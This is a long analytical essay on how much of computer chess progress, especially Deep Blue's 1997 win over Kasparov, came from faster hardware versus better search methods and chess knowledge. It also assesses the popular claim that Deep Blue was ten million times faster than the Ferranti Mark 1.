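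Games against other opponents suggest smaller gains. In the 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. That figure includes some of the effect of better programs, so speed alone may contribute less. A rougher estimate comes from Belle, which was about as fast as Chess 4.7 in 1978. If it was also about as strong, with a rating near 2000, five doublings in speed took it to 2200, a gain of around 40 points per doubling. That is half the average from the 1983 self-play experiment but close to the figure for the ninth ply.

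Hsu and colleagues took the opposite view in 1995, writing that games against people and other machines had confirmed the slope Ken Thompson measured, and that the levelling-off beyond eight plies had not appeared when faster machines arrived. Deep Thought and, to a lesser degree, Carnegie Mellon's Hitech played well above the level that Belle's results predicted for their speed.

These were different programs, however, and Hitech searched only about 120,000 positions a second, fewer than Belle, so speed cannot explain why it did better. Hsu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including more selective search, and evaluation functions with knowledge better suited to deep searches. If they are right, the gains in playing strength from faster hardware held up because the software also improved.

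Selective search had returned by the late 1980s in a different form. Chess 3.6 had used a formula to estimate which moves were worth exploring, whereas ChipTest, the predecessor of Deep Thought, searched deeper wherever it had found only one good reply.

### Later tests for diminishing returns

Heinz summarises other researchers' repeats of the self-play experiments. In 1990 Hans Berliner's group tested Hitech and Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge. An extra ply was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. Search may therefore partly make up for missing knowledge, but each match had only 16 games. Two experiments varied thinking time or speed instead of depth. TechMate gained 156 points for each doubling of its thinking time, and Zugzwang gained 109 for each doubling of its speed, with no decline over nine doublings.

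Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, started from a puzzle. In Othello and checkers, each extra ply helped less than the one before, but in chess a program searching one ply deeper kept scoring roughly 80%. They argued that chess programs made so many mistakes that the diminishing returns were hidden. Heinz did not find their statistics convincing and ran a much larger test with the commercial program Fritz 6:

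| Plies searched | Games | Score of the deeper version | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 84 |

Heinz showed with 95% confidence that the gains were smaller at the greater depths, but he could not say exactly how fast they fell. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels in *Self-Play* and found them higher than Heinz had thought. The deeper version lost about 11% of its games at every depth, while its wins fell from 56% to 36% and draws rose from 31% to 52%. Part of the decline in gains may therefore be because games between stronger players are harder to win.

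The Fritz figures are not directly comparable with Belle's. Fritz cut some lines short and extended others, so its nominal depth was only the main limit on its search, and each additional ply required a different amount of extra computation than it did for Belle.

Hyatt and Newborn (1997) tested for diminishing returns another way, by counting how often an extra ply changed the move chosen by the program Crafty in 347 positions. Between 9 and 14 plies, each new ply changed the move about 15% to 17% of the time, with hardly any decline. This is consistent with Heinz's results, because a new move may be only slightly better than the old one, or no better at all. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the diminishing returns depended on the value of the position and on the quality of the program's evaluation function.

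### What memory added

Chess programs used larger memories as well as faster processors. The extra memory let them keep a transposition table, which stores positions already searched. Different move orders can lead to the same position after three plies at the earliest. For example, White can move a knight and then a bishop, or the bishop and then the knight, with the same reply from Black in between. A two-ply search contains no such repeats, so the table became useful only once machines were fast enough to search deeper.

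Mac Hack already had a transposition table, Chess 4.x had a more sophisticated one, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Belle* lists one among that machine's special hardware. In their 1990 article, Hsu and colleagues wrote that the table helped by avoiding duplicate work and helped even more by making alpha-beta prune better.

The table of stored positions works together with iterative deepening, which Chess 4.x also used. The program searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two, then three, until its time runs out. If each search takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier searches together add only 1/6 + 1/36 + 1/216 and so on, or 20%, to the time of the last one. The table supplies the best move found so far in each stored position, and the program tries that move first. Because alpha-beta depends so heavily on move order, this easily saves more time than the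 earlier searches take.

Without the table, the program would lose most of the results of one search before starting the next. Iterative deepening would still ensure that it had a move ready when time ran out, but it would improve the move order much less. Someone could have proposed this simple idea in 1950, but the Ferranti had too little storage to use it. If each entry takes 10 bytes, the machine's entire fast store would have held 128 entries, leaving no room for the program. Heinz gave Fritz a table of 32 megabytes, enough for over three million entries of that size.

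Endgame databases replace search with memory, and building one requires no chess knowledge beyond the rules. The programmer lists every possible position with a few given pieces, and the computer marks the checkmates and works backwards from them. A position is a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to one that the opponent wins. The computer repeats this until no more positions change, and the remaining positions are draws.

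Four pieces can be placed on the board in 64^4, or about 16.8 million, ways, and five in about 1.07 billion, counting impossible and mirror-image positions. Each extra piece multiplies the storage needed for these positions by about 64, which is six doublings. Exponential growth in memory therefore adds pieces at a steady rate, just as exponential growth in speed adds plies to the search.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson built a database for king and queen against king and rook, an ending described in chess books as a routine win for the queen. Walter Browne, the US champion, played with the queen against Belle and failed on his first attempt to win within the 50 moves allowed.

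## Deep Blue: which parts of its strength came from hardware

Feng-hsiung Hsu started designing a chess machine in 1985, as a student at Carnegie Mellon University. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), he recalled that one of his early goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue, which IBM built around his chips, was about 1,250 times as fast as Belle when it beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. But Hsu and his colleagues had also changed how the machine searched and judged positions, so the match did not isolate the effect of speed.

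### From ChipTest to the 1997 machine

Hsu's first machine, ChipTest, combined a custom chip for generating moves with an ordinary workstation. Its successor, Deep Thought, achieved a grandmaster-level rating of over 2650 across 25 games in 1988. IBM took over the project in 1989.

| Machine | Positions per second | Speed relative to Belle |
|---|---|---|
| ChipTest, 1986 | 50,000 | 0.3 |
| ChipTest, 1987 | 500,000 | 3 |
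| Deep Thought, 1988 | 720,000 | 4.5 |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 100 million | 625 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 1,250 |

Speed grew 4,000-fold in eleven years, doubling every 11 months on average, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years.

Better chips account for only part of this. The tenfold increase in 1987 came partly from programming, since the overhaul removed bugs and gave ChipTest new microcode, the low-level instructions that control its circuits, as well as a newer workstation. A single Deep Blue chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, only four or five times as many as ChipTest in 1987. The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips, with a theoretical peak of about a billion positions a second, and sustained about a fifth of that. Hsu wrote that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team spent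 the time on chess knowledge instead.

Most of the growth after 1987 thus came from using more chips, which reflects spending rather than hardware progress. Hsu pointed out that anyone willing to pay could have used the same chips to build a machine over a hundred times faster than Deep Blue. Fotland (1998) reports in *Deep Blue chip talk* that Hsu estimated the publicity was worth $2 billion to IBM, which helps explain why the company paid for chips that could only play chess.

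### How the 1997 machine divided the search

Deep Blue ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer made of many workstation processors joined by a fast network. It had 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. Hsu describes how they shared a 12-ply search:

1. One processor, the master, searched the first four plies in software, which produced about a thousand positions.
2. All 30 processors searched those positions for another four plies, which multiplied their number by about a thousand again.
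3. The chips searched the last four plies and scored the final positions.

Deep Blue's software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two-thirds of the search depth. This let the team use slow, complicated rules near the top of the search tree, where there were few positions, while the chips did the repetitive work at the bottom.

At the end of each line, the chips followed captures and some checks until they reached what Turing had called a "dead" position. This method is now known as quiescence search. The software also extended the search along lines it classified as forcing. In the 1997 match, the basic search covered about 12 plies, and these extensions reached about 40.

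### Speed, chess knowledge and search methods

Deep Blue's main components fall into three groups, though some of them fit more than one:

| Component | Group | Location |
|---|---|---|
| 480 chips working in parallel | Raw speed | Chips and supercomputer |
| Circuits for generating moves | Raw speed | Chips |
| About 8,000 evaluation features | Chess knowledge | Chips, with values set by software |
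| Opening books | Chess knowledge | Software |
| Endgame databases | Chess knowledge | Small tables on the chips, 20 gigabytes on disk |
| Alpha-beta and quiescence search | Search methods | Software and chips |
| Extensions of forcing lines | Search methods | Mostly software |

The evaluation function took up about two-thirds of each chip's area, according to Fotland. The function's fast part took one clock cycle and covered the features worth the most points. Its slow part took 11 cycles and covered subtler matters such as pawn structure and king safety. Before a king had castled, for instance, the chip scored its safety in the centre and on each wing, then combined the three scores according to how easy castling would be. The chip skipped the slow part when the fast score was already far from what the search needed, so only about 15% of positions required it.

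Hsu's colleague Murray Campbell described the 8,000 features in a lecture later that year. Perhaps half of them came up often and the rest were for rare situations, according to brucemo's newsgroup post *Murray Campbell lecture at University of Washington* (1997). The team had to make a new chip to add a feature, but it could change each feature's weight in software, and did so between games of the match.

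Four grandmasters helped prepare Deep Blue for the rematch. It had a small, hand-tuned opening book and, as a backup, a larger one compiled from 600,000 games. The small book contained the knight sacrifice that Deep Blue played in the sixth and deciding game. According to brucemo, the team had added the move without expecting to reach that position, and kept it because Deep Blue's search scored the resulting position well. The most famous move of that game therefore came from preparation, but it didn't win the game by itself. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, replied to brucemo that Hsu had found a report of an international master who took Kasparov's side of the same position against the PC program Genius 5 and won easily.

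The endgame databases covered every position with five or fewer pieces and some with six. *Deep Blue--Part III* (Price, 1998), an account of a talk by Hsu, reports that Hsu thought Deep Blue never consulted the databases on disk during the match, but wasn't certain. If he was right, those 20 gigabytes didn't affect the result, though knowing about them may have worried Kasparov.

The benefit of a search method is easier to express as an equivalent increase in speed. Hsu cites an early measurement in which quiescence search was worth four extra plies. It made the search two to four times larger, whereas four ordinary plies would have made it up to a thousand times larger. On those figures, quiescence search was worth up to a 250-fold to 500-fold increase in speed.

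### How far "brute force" fits

A brute-force program wins by examining enormous numbers of positions, with little judgement about which of them matter. Hsu's statements give some support to describing Deep Blue this way. In his 1998 talk he said a program needed to search about 13 plies deep to beat Kasparov, on a scale that adjusted for differences between machines. He put Hitech at 9, Deep Thought at 10 and the Deep Blue prototype at 11. His slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, show rating against this depth under a heading about speed.

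Deep Blue's greater speed is enough to explain how much deeper it searched than Belle. Belle searched eight plies. If each additional ply takes six times as much computation, a 1,250-fold increase in speed should add four more, and Deep Blue's basic search was indeed about 12 plies deep. If we take Belle's rating as 2200 and Deep Blue's performance against Kasparov as 2875, the gain is 66 points per doubling of speed, close to the 73 that Neil Thompson and colleagues found across many programs. But Belle's rating is on the US scale and Deep Blue's is on the international one, and both estimates of the gain per doubling include improvements in software.

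Deep Blue's search depth also depended on alpha-beta pruning. In the three minutes available for an average move, it could examine 36 billion positions. A plain minimax search would have reached that number before finishing its seventh ply, so without alpha-beta Deep Blue would have searched less deeply than Belle. Completing 12 plies without pruning would have taken over 500 years. Deep Blue's rivals also used alpha-beta, so pruning doesn't explain why Deep Blue was better.

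By the late 1990s Hsu no longer put speed first. He wrote that computing speed alone "apparently didn't suffice" in the 1996 match, and that he designed the 1997 chip to hold as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible, with speed as the secondary aim. He wrote this after Deep Blue had won, and it is more flattering to credit knowledge than money, but the share of the chip devoted to evaluation shows that he acted on this priority.

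### The loss to Fritz in 1995

In May 1995 IBM's machine entered the world computer chess championship in Hong Kong. Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* lists it as "Deep Blue Prototype", in third place with 3½ points out of five. It lost to the eventual winner, Fritz, which ran on a 90-megahertz Pentium PC. Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveiled its Deep Blue chess supercomputer prototype 30 years ago today* presents the loss as evidence that brute force could not easily overcome Fritz's opening book and chess knowledge.

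The details only partly support that interpretation. The prototype was really Deep Thought 2, an older machine, because the new chips existed only in simulation. Hsu (1995), in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, gave three reasons for the defeat:

- Fritz reached a known opening by an unusual order of moves. The team's game database contained the warning that castling was bad in this position, but the automatically generated opening book stopped just before it, and the machine castled.
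- The chips could not recognise repeated positions, which can lead to a draw. The machine was therefore blind to repetitions in the last four plies of its search, and Hsu thought it would otherwise have avoided castling.
- The machine was playing over a telephone line. It later found a good defensive move, but the line failed and after the restart it didn't have enough time to find the move again.

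The telephone failure was bad luck. The other two faults were gaps in knowledge and in the search method, and the machine lost the game because of them despite its speed. The team had dealt with both by 1997. Grandmasters prepared the openings, and the chip had a repetition detector that compared each position with the previous 32.

Hsu also wrote that his machine had "pretty much clobbered" Fritz in test games, though he published no scores, and that before the last round he had put its chance of winning the championship at 90%. A single loss would be unremarkable even if the machine was much stronger, since with a 200-point rating advantage it would still be expected to drop about a quarter of the available points.

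Fritz also searched faster than its hardware alone would allow. It used null-move search, in which the program lets one side move twice in a row. If the second move still does not give that side a good score, the first move contained no serious threat, and the program can stop examining it. In ChessBase's *Thirty years happy birthday Fritz* (2021), Fritz's programmer Frans Morsch says that this made one version ten times faster but caused a few oversights. A tenfold speedup is worth about 1.3 plies. Deep Blue did not use this method, so comparing the two machines by positions per second exaggerates the difference in how well they could search.

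### Between the two matches with Kasparov

In February 1996 Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov and was level with him after four, but he won the last two and took the match 4–2. Hsu believed that Kasparov had identified Deep Blue's weaknesses. Fifteen months later Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. Its speed had only doubled between the matches, so they look like a test of how much the new chess knowledge helped.

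brucemo came away from Campbell's lecture with the impression that the team had hardly touched the search that year and had worked intensively on the evaluation function. Hsu's account differs slightly: besides having more features and the repetition detector, the new chip could skip irrelevant moves near the end of the search and extend some lines. According to Price, Hsu said the new machine was 3 to 10 times faster than the old one when better selective search was included. Effective speed may therefore have grown more than positions per second, which only doubled.

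By the Elo formula, a score of two points out of six corresponds to a player rated 120 points below Kasparov, and 3½ out of six to one rated 59 points above him, an improvement of nearly 180 points. Even at a generous 100 points per doubling of speed, the extra raw speed would account for only slightly more than half of the improvement.

Six games are far too few to support this calculation. Deep Blue's score rose from 33% to 58%, a gain of 25 percentage points, but the standard error of that gain is about 21 points, even after allowing for the draws. The matches are therefore consistent with a large improvement, a small one or none. They also don't establish who was stronger in 1997. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. A machine rated 100 points below Kasparov would still win about one match in ten.

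A machine rated 400 points below Kasparov would win a match like this one less than once in ten thousand attempts, so Deep Blue was near world-championship level. Hsu calculated a performance rating of about 2875 but said the sample was too small to take the figure seriously.

The match score also reflects more than playing strength. The games were not independent trials of a fixed machine against a fixed opponent. The team changed the evaluation after losing the first game and later increased the importance of king safety. Kasparov could not study Deep Blue's earlier games. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* describes the team's preparations as secret and says that he arrived with his highest rating yet, 2820, after a superb tournament. In IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Blue 2 Chess Chip*, Hsu recalls that some of the machine's moves put Kasparov under great psychological pressure.

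Some of the better evidence that the evaluation mattered comes from the team's own tests. According to Price, Hsu's colleagues wanted to keep the 1996 chips and improve only the software, because there was barely time to make new ones. Hsu spent six months redesigning the chip anyway, working 70 to 100 hours a week. When the team tested the new version against the old, it was so much better that the others quickly agreed to switch. Price gives no scores for these tests.

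### Ten games with a slowed-down chip

Hsu also reported a test that comes closer to separating knowledge from speed. In early 1997 a single chip played ten games against two leading PC programs and won them all. According to his 1999 article, the chip's clock ran at 70% of its usual rate, and a hardware bug reduced its efficiency to between 10% and 20%. The chip therefore ran at 7% to 14% of its normal speed, or roughly 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second. This was about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a 180-megahertz Pentium Pro.

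Hsu concluded with 95% confidence that the slowed chip was at least 200 points stronger than the PC programs. His arithmetic is sound, since a player with a 200-point advantage would win ten games in a row at most about 6% of the time.

Price gives two examples of what the extra knowledge did. In one game the PC program Rebel allowed an exchange that left Deep Blue with two widely separated passed pawns, which a single king could not stop. In the other, Deep Blue gave up a rook for a pawn next to Rebel's king. Rebel calculated that it was more than two pawns ahead, while Deep Blue rated its own position as slightly better. Several moves later, Rebel's evaluation of its position fell sharply. The chip had specific circuits for both kinds of position.

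The accounts agree on the score but disagree about the conditions:

| Account | Speed of the chip | Reason for the reduction | PC hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 1999 | 7% to 14% of normal | A hardware bug | Pentium Pro, 180 MHz |
| Price, from Hsu's 1998 talk | 100,000 to 250,000 positions a second | A deliberate attempt to match the PCs | Not stated |
| brucemo, from Campbell's 1997 lecture | 2 million positions a second | Some search extensions switched off | Pentium, 90 MHz |

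The difference matters because if the chip ran at two million positions a second against 90-megahertz PCs, it had at least a tenfold advantage in speed, which might by itself have been worth 240 points or more. The games would then be weak evidence about the chip's knowledge. But brucemo warned that his notes might contain mistakes and that he might have confused two sets of games. Hyatt answered by quoting an earlier message in which Hsu said the chip had run at about a tenth of its normal speed. Hsu's version is more likely to be right, since he designed the chip and gave roughly the same speed on several occasions.

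Nobody outside the team could check the games. When Price asked for the moves, Hsu declined, saying that he did not want to help future competitors. He added that he wasn't sure anyone had saved them. He hoped to sell a chess chip to consumers, so he had a commercial interest in a crushing win over PC programs. After 30 more games, some with several chips, his machines had scored a total of 38 points out of 40, which he converted to an advantage of 300 to 500 rating points. But he volunteered that this figure had no bearing on real playing strength, because his machines had repeatedly exploited the same weaknesses in the PC programs.

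The slowed chip probably beat the PC programs convincingly, and better evaluation was probably a large part of the reason. The size of the advantage is much less certain.

Games against people suggest a similar conclusion about the full machine's speed. Deep Blue Junior, which ran on one workstation with at most 16 chips, won more than three-quarters of the points against the grandmasters working on the project. Hsu put its strength at over 2700, among the top ten players in the world. If that figure and the 2875 for the full machine were both right, thirty times as many chips added less than 200 points. Both figures are unreliable, however, and practice games against employees differ from a match against a hostile opponent.

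### A chip for one game

In Hsu's test, the slowed chip searched as many positions per second as a PC program, but it did far more computation on each one. Hsu estimated in 1999 that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. Using elaborate knowledge on a PC slowed the search. The program Chess System Tal examined only about 3,000 positions a second, and Hsu told Price that its treatment of king safety resembled Deep Blue's. The custom chips let Deep Blue use that kind of knowledge without giving up speed, so some of its advantage in knowledge depended on hardware.

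The chip was modest by the standards of 1997. It had 1.5 million transistors, a quarter as many as a Pentium II, according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*, and its clock ran at 24 megahertz. Fotland described its manufacturing process as old technology. Yet at full speed it searched 7 to 14 times as many positions as the best program on a 180-megahertz PC. This advantage came from designing the circuits for chess rather than from general hardware progress, which had benefited the PC more.

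The design of Deep Blue's chess chip was largely an algorithm. The chip generated moves on a grid of 64 small circuits, one for each square. To find a capture, the grid sent signals from every piece of the side to move along the lines that piece attacked. It selected the most valuable enemy piece that a signal reached, then sent signals back from that square to find the least valuable piece that could take it. This found promising captures first, which makes alpha-beta search more efficient. Working out every possible capture to produce just one would be wasteful in software, but the circuits did it simultaneously and lost no time.

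The repetition detector was another method that made sense only in hardware. A program normally looks up a position in a table, which takes about the same time however many positions the table holds. Hsu's circuit compared the position with each earlier one in turn. This is slower in theory, but each comparison took only the time for a signal to pass through a few transistors, while software would need several instructions. The circuit could also detect that a position was about to repeat, which an ordinary table could not.

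This makes it difficult to say how much compute Deep Blue used, since there are two valid ways to count it. One is to count the software instructions needed to imitate it. At 40,000 instructions per position, 200 million positions a second would take 8 trillion instructions a second. In his 1998 talk Hsu gave a figure of 10,000 instructions per position, which makes 2 trillion. On this measure, most of Deep Blue's advantage looks like greater computing power. The other way is to count the chip's own clock cycles. The chip needed only about ten per position, so the advantage from Hsu's design looks like a much more efficient algorithm.

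General progress in chip-making still contributed. It let Hsu fit the move generator, the evaluation function and the search control onto one chip, and he expected finer manufacturing to contribute much more. Deep Blue's chips were made with a 0.6-micron process, where the number is the approximate size of the smallest features. Hsu estimated that a new design made with a 0.35-micron process would search 30 million positions a second. At 0.18 microns, one chip with four chess processors could outperform all 480 chips in Deep Blue.

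Engineers have to redo a specialised design to benefit from such improvements, and Price says that designing, testing and debugging a new chess chip normally takes a year. Programs for PCs ran faster on each new processor without that work. In 2006, one of them beat a world champion while examining about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed.

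## The claim that Deep Blue was ten million times faster than the Ferranti Mark 1

A popular summary of the hardware progress between Prinz's program and Deep Blue is that Deep Blue was "10 million times faster" than the Ferranti Mark 1. (The usual wording also credits the 1951 chess program to Strachey instead of Prinz.) The figure comes from dividing the two machines' speeds. The Ferranti took 1.2 milliseconds per instruction, or 833 instructions a second, while the IBM supercomputer inside Deep Blue performed 11.38 billion floating-point operations a second. The ratio is about 14 million, rounded down to 10 million.

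A factor of 14 million is 23.7 doublings, or one every 1.9 years from 1951 to 1997. That is close to the two years of Moore's law, but the agreement is partly luck, since Moore's law describes chips and the Ferranti had none. Its main components were about 1,600 pentodes and 2,000 diodes, all glass valves, according to Our Computer Heritage's *Systems Architecture of the Ferranti Mark I and Mark I\* computers* (2024).

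### Where the factor of 14 million came from

The University of Manchester's *The Ferranti Mark 1* supports the figure of 1.2 milliseconds, giving it as the machine's basic speed, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the prototype. That speed applies to additions and similar operations, and Our Computer Heritage gives 0.96 milliseconds for most other instructions. If every instruction had taken 0.96 milliseconds, the ratio would be 11 million, so rounding down to ten million was reasonable.

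The Ferranti's clock ran at 100,000 cycles a second, and an addition took 120 cycles, partly because the machine handled numbers one binary digit at a time. Deep Blue's supercomputer had 30 processors, each running at somewhere between 120 and 200 million cycles a second, which is 1,200 to 2,000 times as fast. Together, the faster clock and the number of processors account for a factor of 36,000 to 60,000. The remaining factor of roughly 230 to 380 came from doing more work in each cycle. Faster components therefore explain only part of the ratio. Some of the rest came from buying more processors, and some from engineers' ideas about how to arrange a processor's circuits.

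### Instructions and floating-point operations

The 11.38 billion figure comes from LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a large set of linear equations. The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by this test, put Deep Blue's machine in 259th place. The Ferranti had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, and many simple-sounding calculations took it dozens of instructions. A reciprocal took 95 milliseconds, as long as 79 additions, according to ferut.ca, a tribute site about the second Ferranti Mark 1, which went to the University of Toronto. Counting a Ferranti instruction as equal to a floating-point operation therefore makes the older machine look faster than it was.

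A speed reported in 1951 gives a slightly fairer comparison. The Engineer's *The world's first general purpose computer* quotes the magazine's report from that year, which said the Mark 1 could multiply 600 pairs of ten-digit numbers in two seconds, or 300 pairs a second. This is slower than the 2.16-millisecond multiplication time suggests, as expected if each multiplication also needed one 1.2-millisecond instruction to move a number. At 300 operations a second, the ratio rises to 38 million.

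The Toronto machine's timings allow a closer comparison with LINPACK. According to ferut.ca, inverting an n × n matrix took 0.04n³ seconds. The standard method needs about 2n³ additions and multiplications, so the machine did about 50 a second. On this basis, Deep Blue's supercomputer was 230 million times faster.

That comparison also includes the effects of the small memory. According to the site, an 80 × 80 matrix was well within the machine's capacity, but it has 6,400 entries and the fast store could hold only 256 full-length numbers, so the program must have spent some of its time on drum transfers. None of the speed ratios account for breakdowns. The formula gives a time of 5.7 hours for the job, but one account on the same site says the machine could not be relied on to run for more than about half an hour without a failure, even with six hours of maintenance a day.

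A LINPACK score is the wrong measurement for chess, which needs hardly any floating-point arithmetic. The computer chess championship shows how misleading the score can be. Friedel (2026) recalls in *How much faster are computers today?* that the program Cray Blitz won two world championships in a row on the Cray-1, a supercomputer that performed 130 million floating-point operations a second. The previous champion, Belle, was a special-purpose machine that would have scored very low on LINPACK.

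### Counting the chess chips

The figure of 11.38 billion, and therefore the popular ratio, also leaves out Deep Blue's 480 chess chips. These chips examined nearly all of the machine's positions, but they could not have contributed to a test that involved solving linear equations.

Positions per second seems the obvious alternative. Prinz's program tried about one move every two seconds and Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, a ratio of 400 million to one. That is 28.6 doublings, or one every 1.6 years.

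The ratio compares different units, however. It understates the difference in speed because Deep Blue's chips scored positions and Prinz's program did not. But better programming on the same Ferranti would have reduced the ratio. At Turing's estimate of 30 moves a second, Deep Blue was only about 7 million times faster. Using one estimate for the 1951 computer instead of the other changes the ratio by a factor of 60.

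Hsu estimated that imitating Deep Blue's chips would take 2 trillion to 8 trillion instructions a second. By that measure, Deep Blue was 2.4 billion to 9.6 billion times faster than the Ferranti Mark 1, but these ratios include the gain from clever circuit design as if it were raw speed.

### What the extra speed buys in search depth

With plain minimax and a branching factor of b, a machine S times as fast can search

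log(S)/log(b)

plies deeper in the same time. With S = 1.4 × 10^7 and b = 35, that is 4.6 plies. Alpha-beta at its best replaces b with about √b, which halves the bottom of the fraction and doubles the result to 9.2 plies. Hsu and his colleagues' practical figure of a sixfold increase in speed per ply gives 9.2 as well.

The same calculation works for the other ratios:

| Ferranti, per second | Deep Blue, per second | Ratio | Years per doubling | Extra plies, plain minimax | Extra plies, alpha-beta at its best |
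|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 833 instructions | 11.38 billion floating-point operations | 14 million | 1.9 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 300 multiplications | 11.38 billion floating-point operations | 38 million | 1.8 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 50 matrix operations | 11.38 billion floating-point operations | 230 million | 1.7 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Half a move tried | 200 million positions | 400 million | 1.6 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| 833 instructions | 2 to 8 trillion equivalent instructions | 2.4 to 9.6 billion | 1.4 to 1.5 | 6.1 to 6.5 | 12 to 13 |

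The largest ratio is 700 times the smallest, but that difference adds less than two plies of depth to a plain search and less than four to a search with alpha-beta. The ten-million figure is badly constructed, but this matters less than one might think in explaining Deep Blue's chess. Whether the program had alpha-beta matters more than which of these ratios is right.

### Dividing the credit between hardware and alpha-beta

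Suppose a program on the Ferranti has three minutes for each move and examines positions at Prinz's rate, so it gets through 90 of them. A machine 14 million times as fast gets through about 1.2 billion. The number of plies each machine can complete depends on the method:

| | Plain minimax | Alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| Ferranti Mark 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 million times as fast | 5 | 10 |

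Together, the faster machine and the better algorithm, alpha-beta, deepen the search from one ply to ten, a gain of nine plies. If the hardware comes first, it adds four plies and alpha-beta then adds five, so hardware accounts for 44% of the gain. If alpha-beta comes first, it adds one ply and the hardware then adds eight, so hardware accounts for 89%. "It was hardware, not algorithms" is therefore ill-defined as a statement about shares, because the shares depend on the order of the two changes.

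Using ratios of depth is not a reliable way to avoid this, because the ratios depend on the starting speed. In the table, the hardware multiplies the depth by five whichever method the program uses, and alpha-beta doubles it on either machine. But at Turing's rate of 30 positions a second, a plain search on the Ferranti would complete two plies, and the same 14-million-fold speedup would take it to seven, multiplying the depth by only 3.5. There is also no particular reason to measure chess progress by ratios of depth, which would treat going from one ply to two as equal to going from five to ten.

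If a programmer in 1951 could have had either Deep Blue's speed or alpha-beta, but not both, the speed would have been far more useful. It would have allowed a search of five plies, compared with two for alpha-beta. The popular view is right in this narrow sense, but five plies is still far short of the 12 that Deep Blue searched.

The order of events also helps explain why people credit the hardware. Programmers had alpha-beta by the early 1960s, when their machines were too slow to gain much from it. Most of the increase in speed came later, so anyone watching from 1965 onwards would have seen each new machine search deeper with the same algorithm, even though alpha-beta was doubling the effect of every speedup.

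### What each machine cost

The ratio also needs to be adjusted for price if it is to measure hardware progress. The Toronto machine cost $300,000, which ferut.ca converts to about $3.6 million in 2024 dollars. According to History of Information, the machine was meant for Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, but contracts over £100,000 were cancelled after a change of government, and Toronto bought it at a greatly reduced price. It is unclear how much higher the normal price was.

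IBM built Deep Blue for its own use, so there is no sale price to compare with that of the Toronto machine, which cost roughly $1.8 million in 1997 money. If the supercomputer in Deep Blue cost ten times as much, or $18 million, speed per dollar grew 1.4-million-fold and doubled every 2.3 years instead of every 1.9. If it cost a hundred times as much, speed per dollar still grew about 140,000-fold, doubling every 2.7 years. Each tenfold increase in budget accounts for only 3.3 of the 23.7 doublings, so most of the popular ratio is real hardware progress at any plausible price.

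Friedel says the Cray-1 cost $8 million, or about $35 million today, nearly ten times the price of the Toronto machine after inflation. Again counting one instruction as one floating-point operation, the Cray-1 was about 156,000 times as fast as the Ferranti, but speed per dollar had grown only 16,000-fold. Larger budgets account for about a fifth of the doublings in speed.

The price matters more for the chess chips, because Belle was already an example of cheap specialised chess hardware. Belle cost $17,000, or around $33,000 in 1997 money, so the 1,250 Belles needed to equal Deep Blue's speed would have cost about $41 million. If IBM spent more than that on Deep Blue, it got less speed per dollar, after inflation, than Thompson and Condon had in 1980. The comparison favours Belle, since $17,000 probably covers parts but not its designers' time, and 1,250 separate machines searching the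 same position together would have wasted much of their computation.

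## Separating hardware from software in chess progress

Deep Blue never played another match after 1997, and programs on ordinary computers took about a decade to catch up with it. In 2006, the PC program Deep Fritz beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, running on two Intel processors and searching at a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. The blog post *Chess: Computer v. Human* quotes an article that put Deep Fritz near Deep Blue's level with far less brute force. Deep Fritz's programmers had evidently found ways to get more out of each position it searched. But PCs had also become much faster since 1997, and one match can't show how much each change contributed.

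A more direct test is to run an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old one. The journalist Albert Silver did something like this after hearing two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claim that ten years of progress in chess programs had come entirely from faster computers. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) ran Komodo, that year's top program, on a smartphone and played it against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a fast desktop. He measured Komodo running about 50 times slower on the phone than on the desktop.

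Komodo won four games and drew two. Five points out of six corresponds to a lead of 280 Elo points. Silver ran only six games because he had to enter every move by hand, so luck could have strongly affected the score. But even a tie would have meant that eight years of better programming made up for a fiftyfold difference in speed.

### Four combinations of program and machine

A complete comparison needs the strength of both programs on both machines. Suppose the ratings came out like this (the numbers are invented):

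| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2000 | 2500 |
| New program | 2700 | 3400 |

The new machine alone adds 500 points and the new program alone adds 700, but together they add 1,400. Hardware therefore accounts for 36% of the total gain (500 points) if the machine comes first and 50% (700 points) if it comes after the program. The shares differ because 200 of the points appear only when both changes are made.

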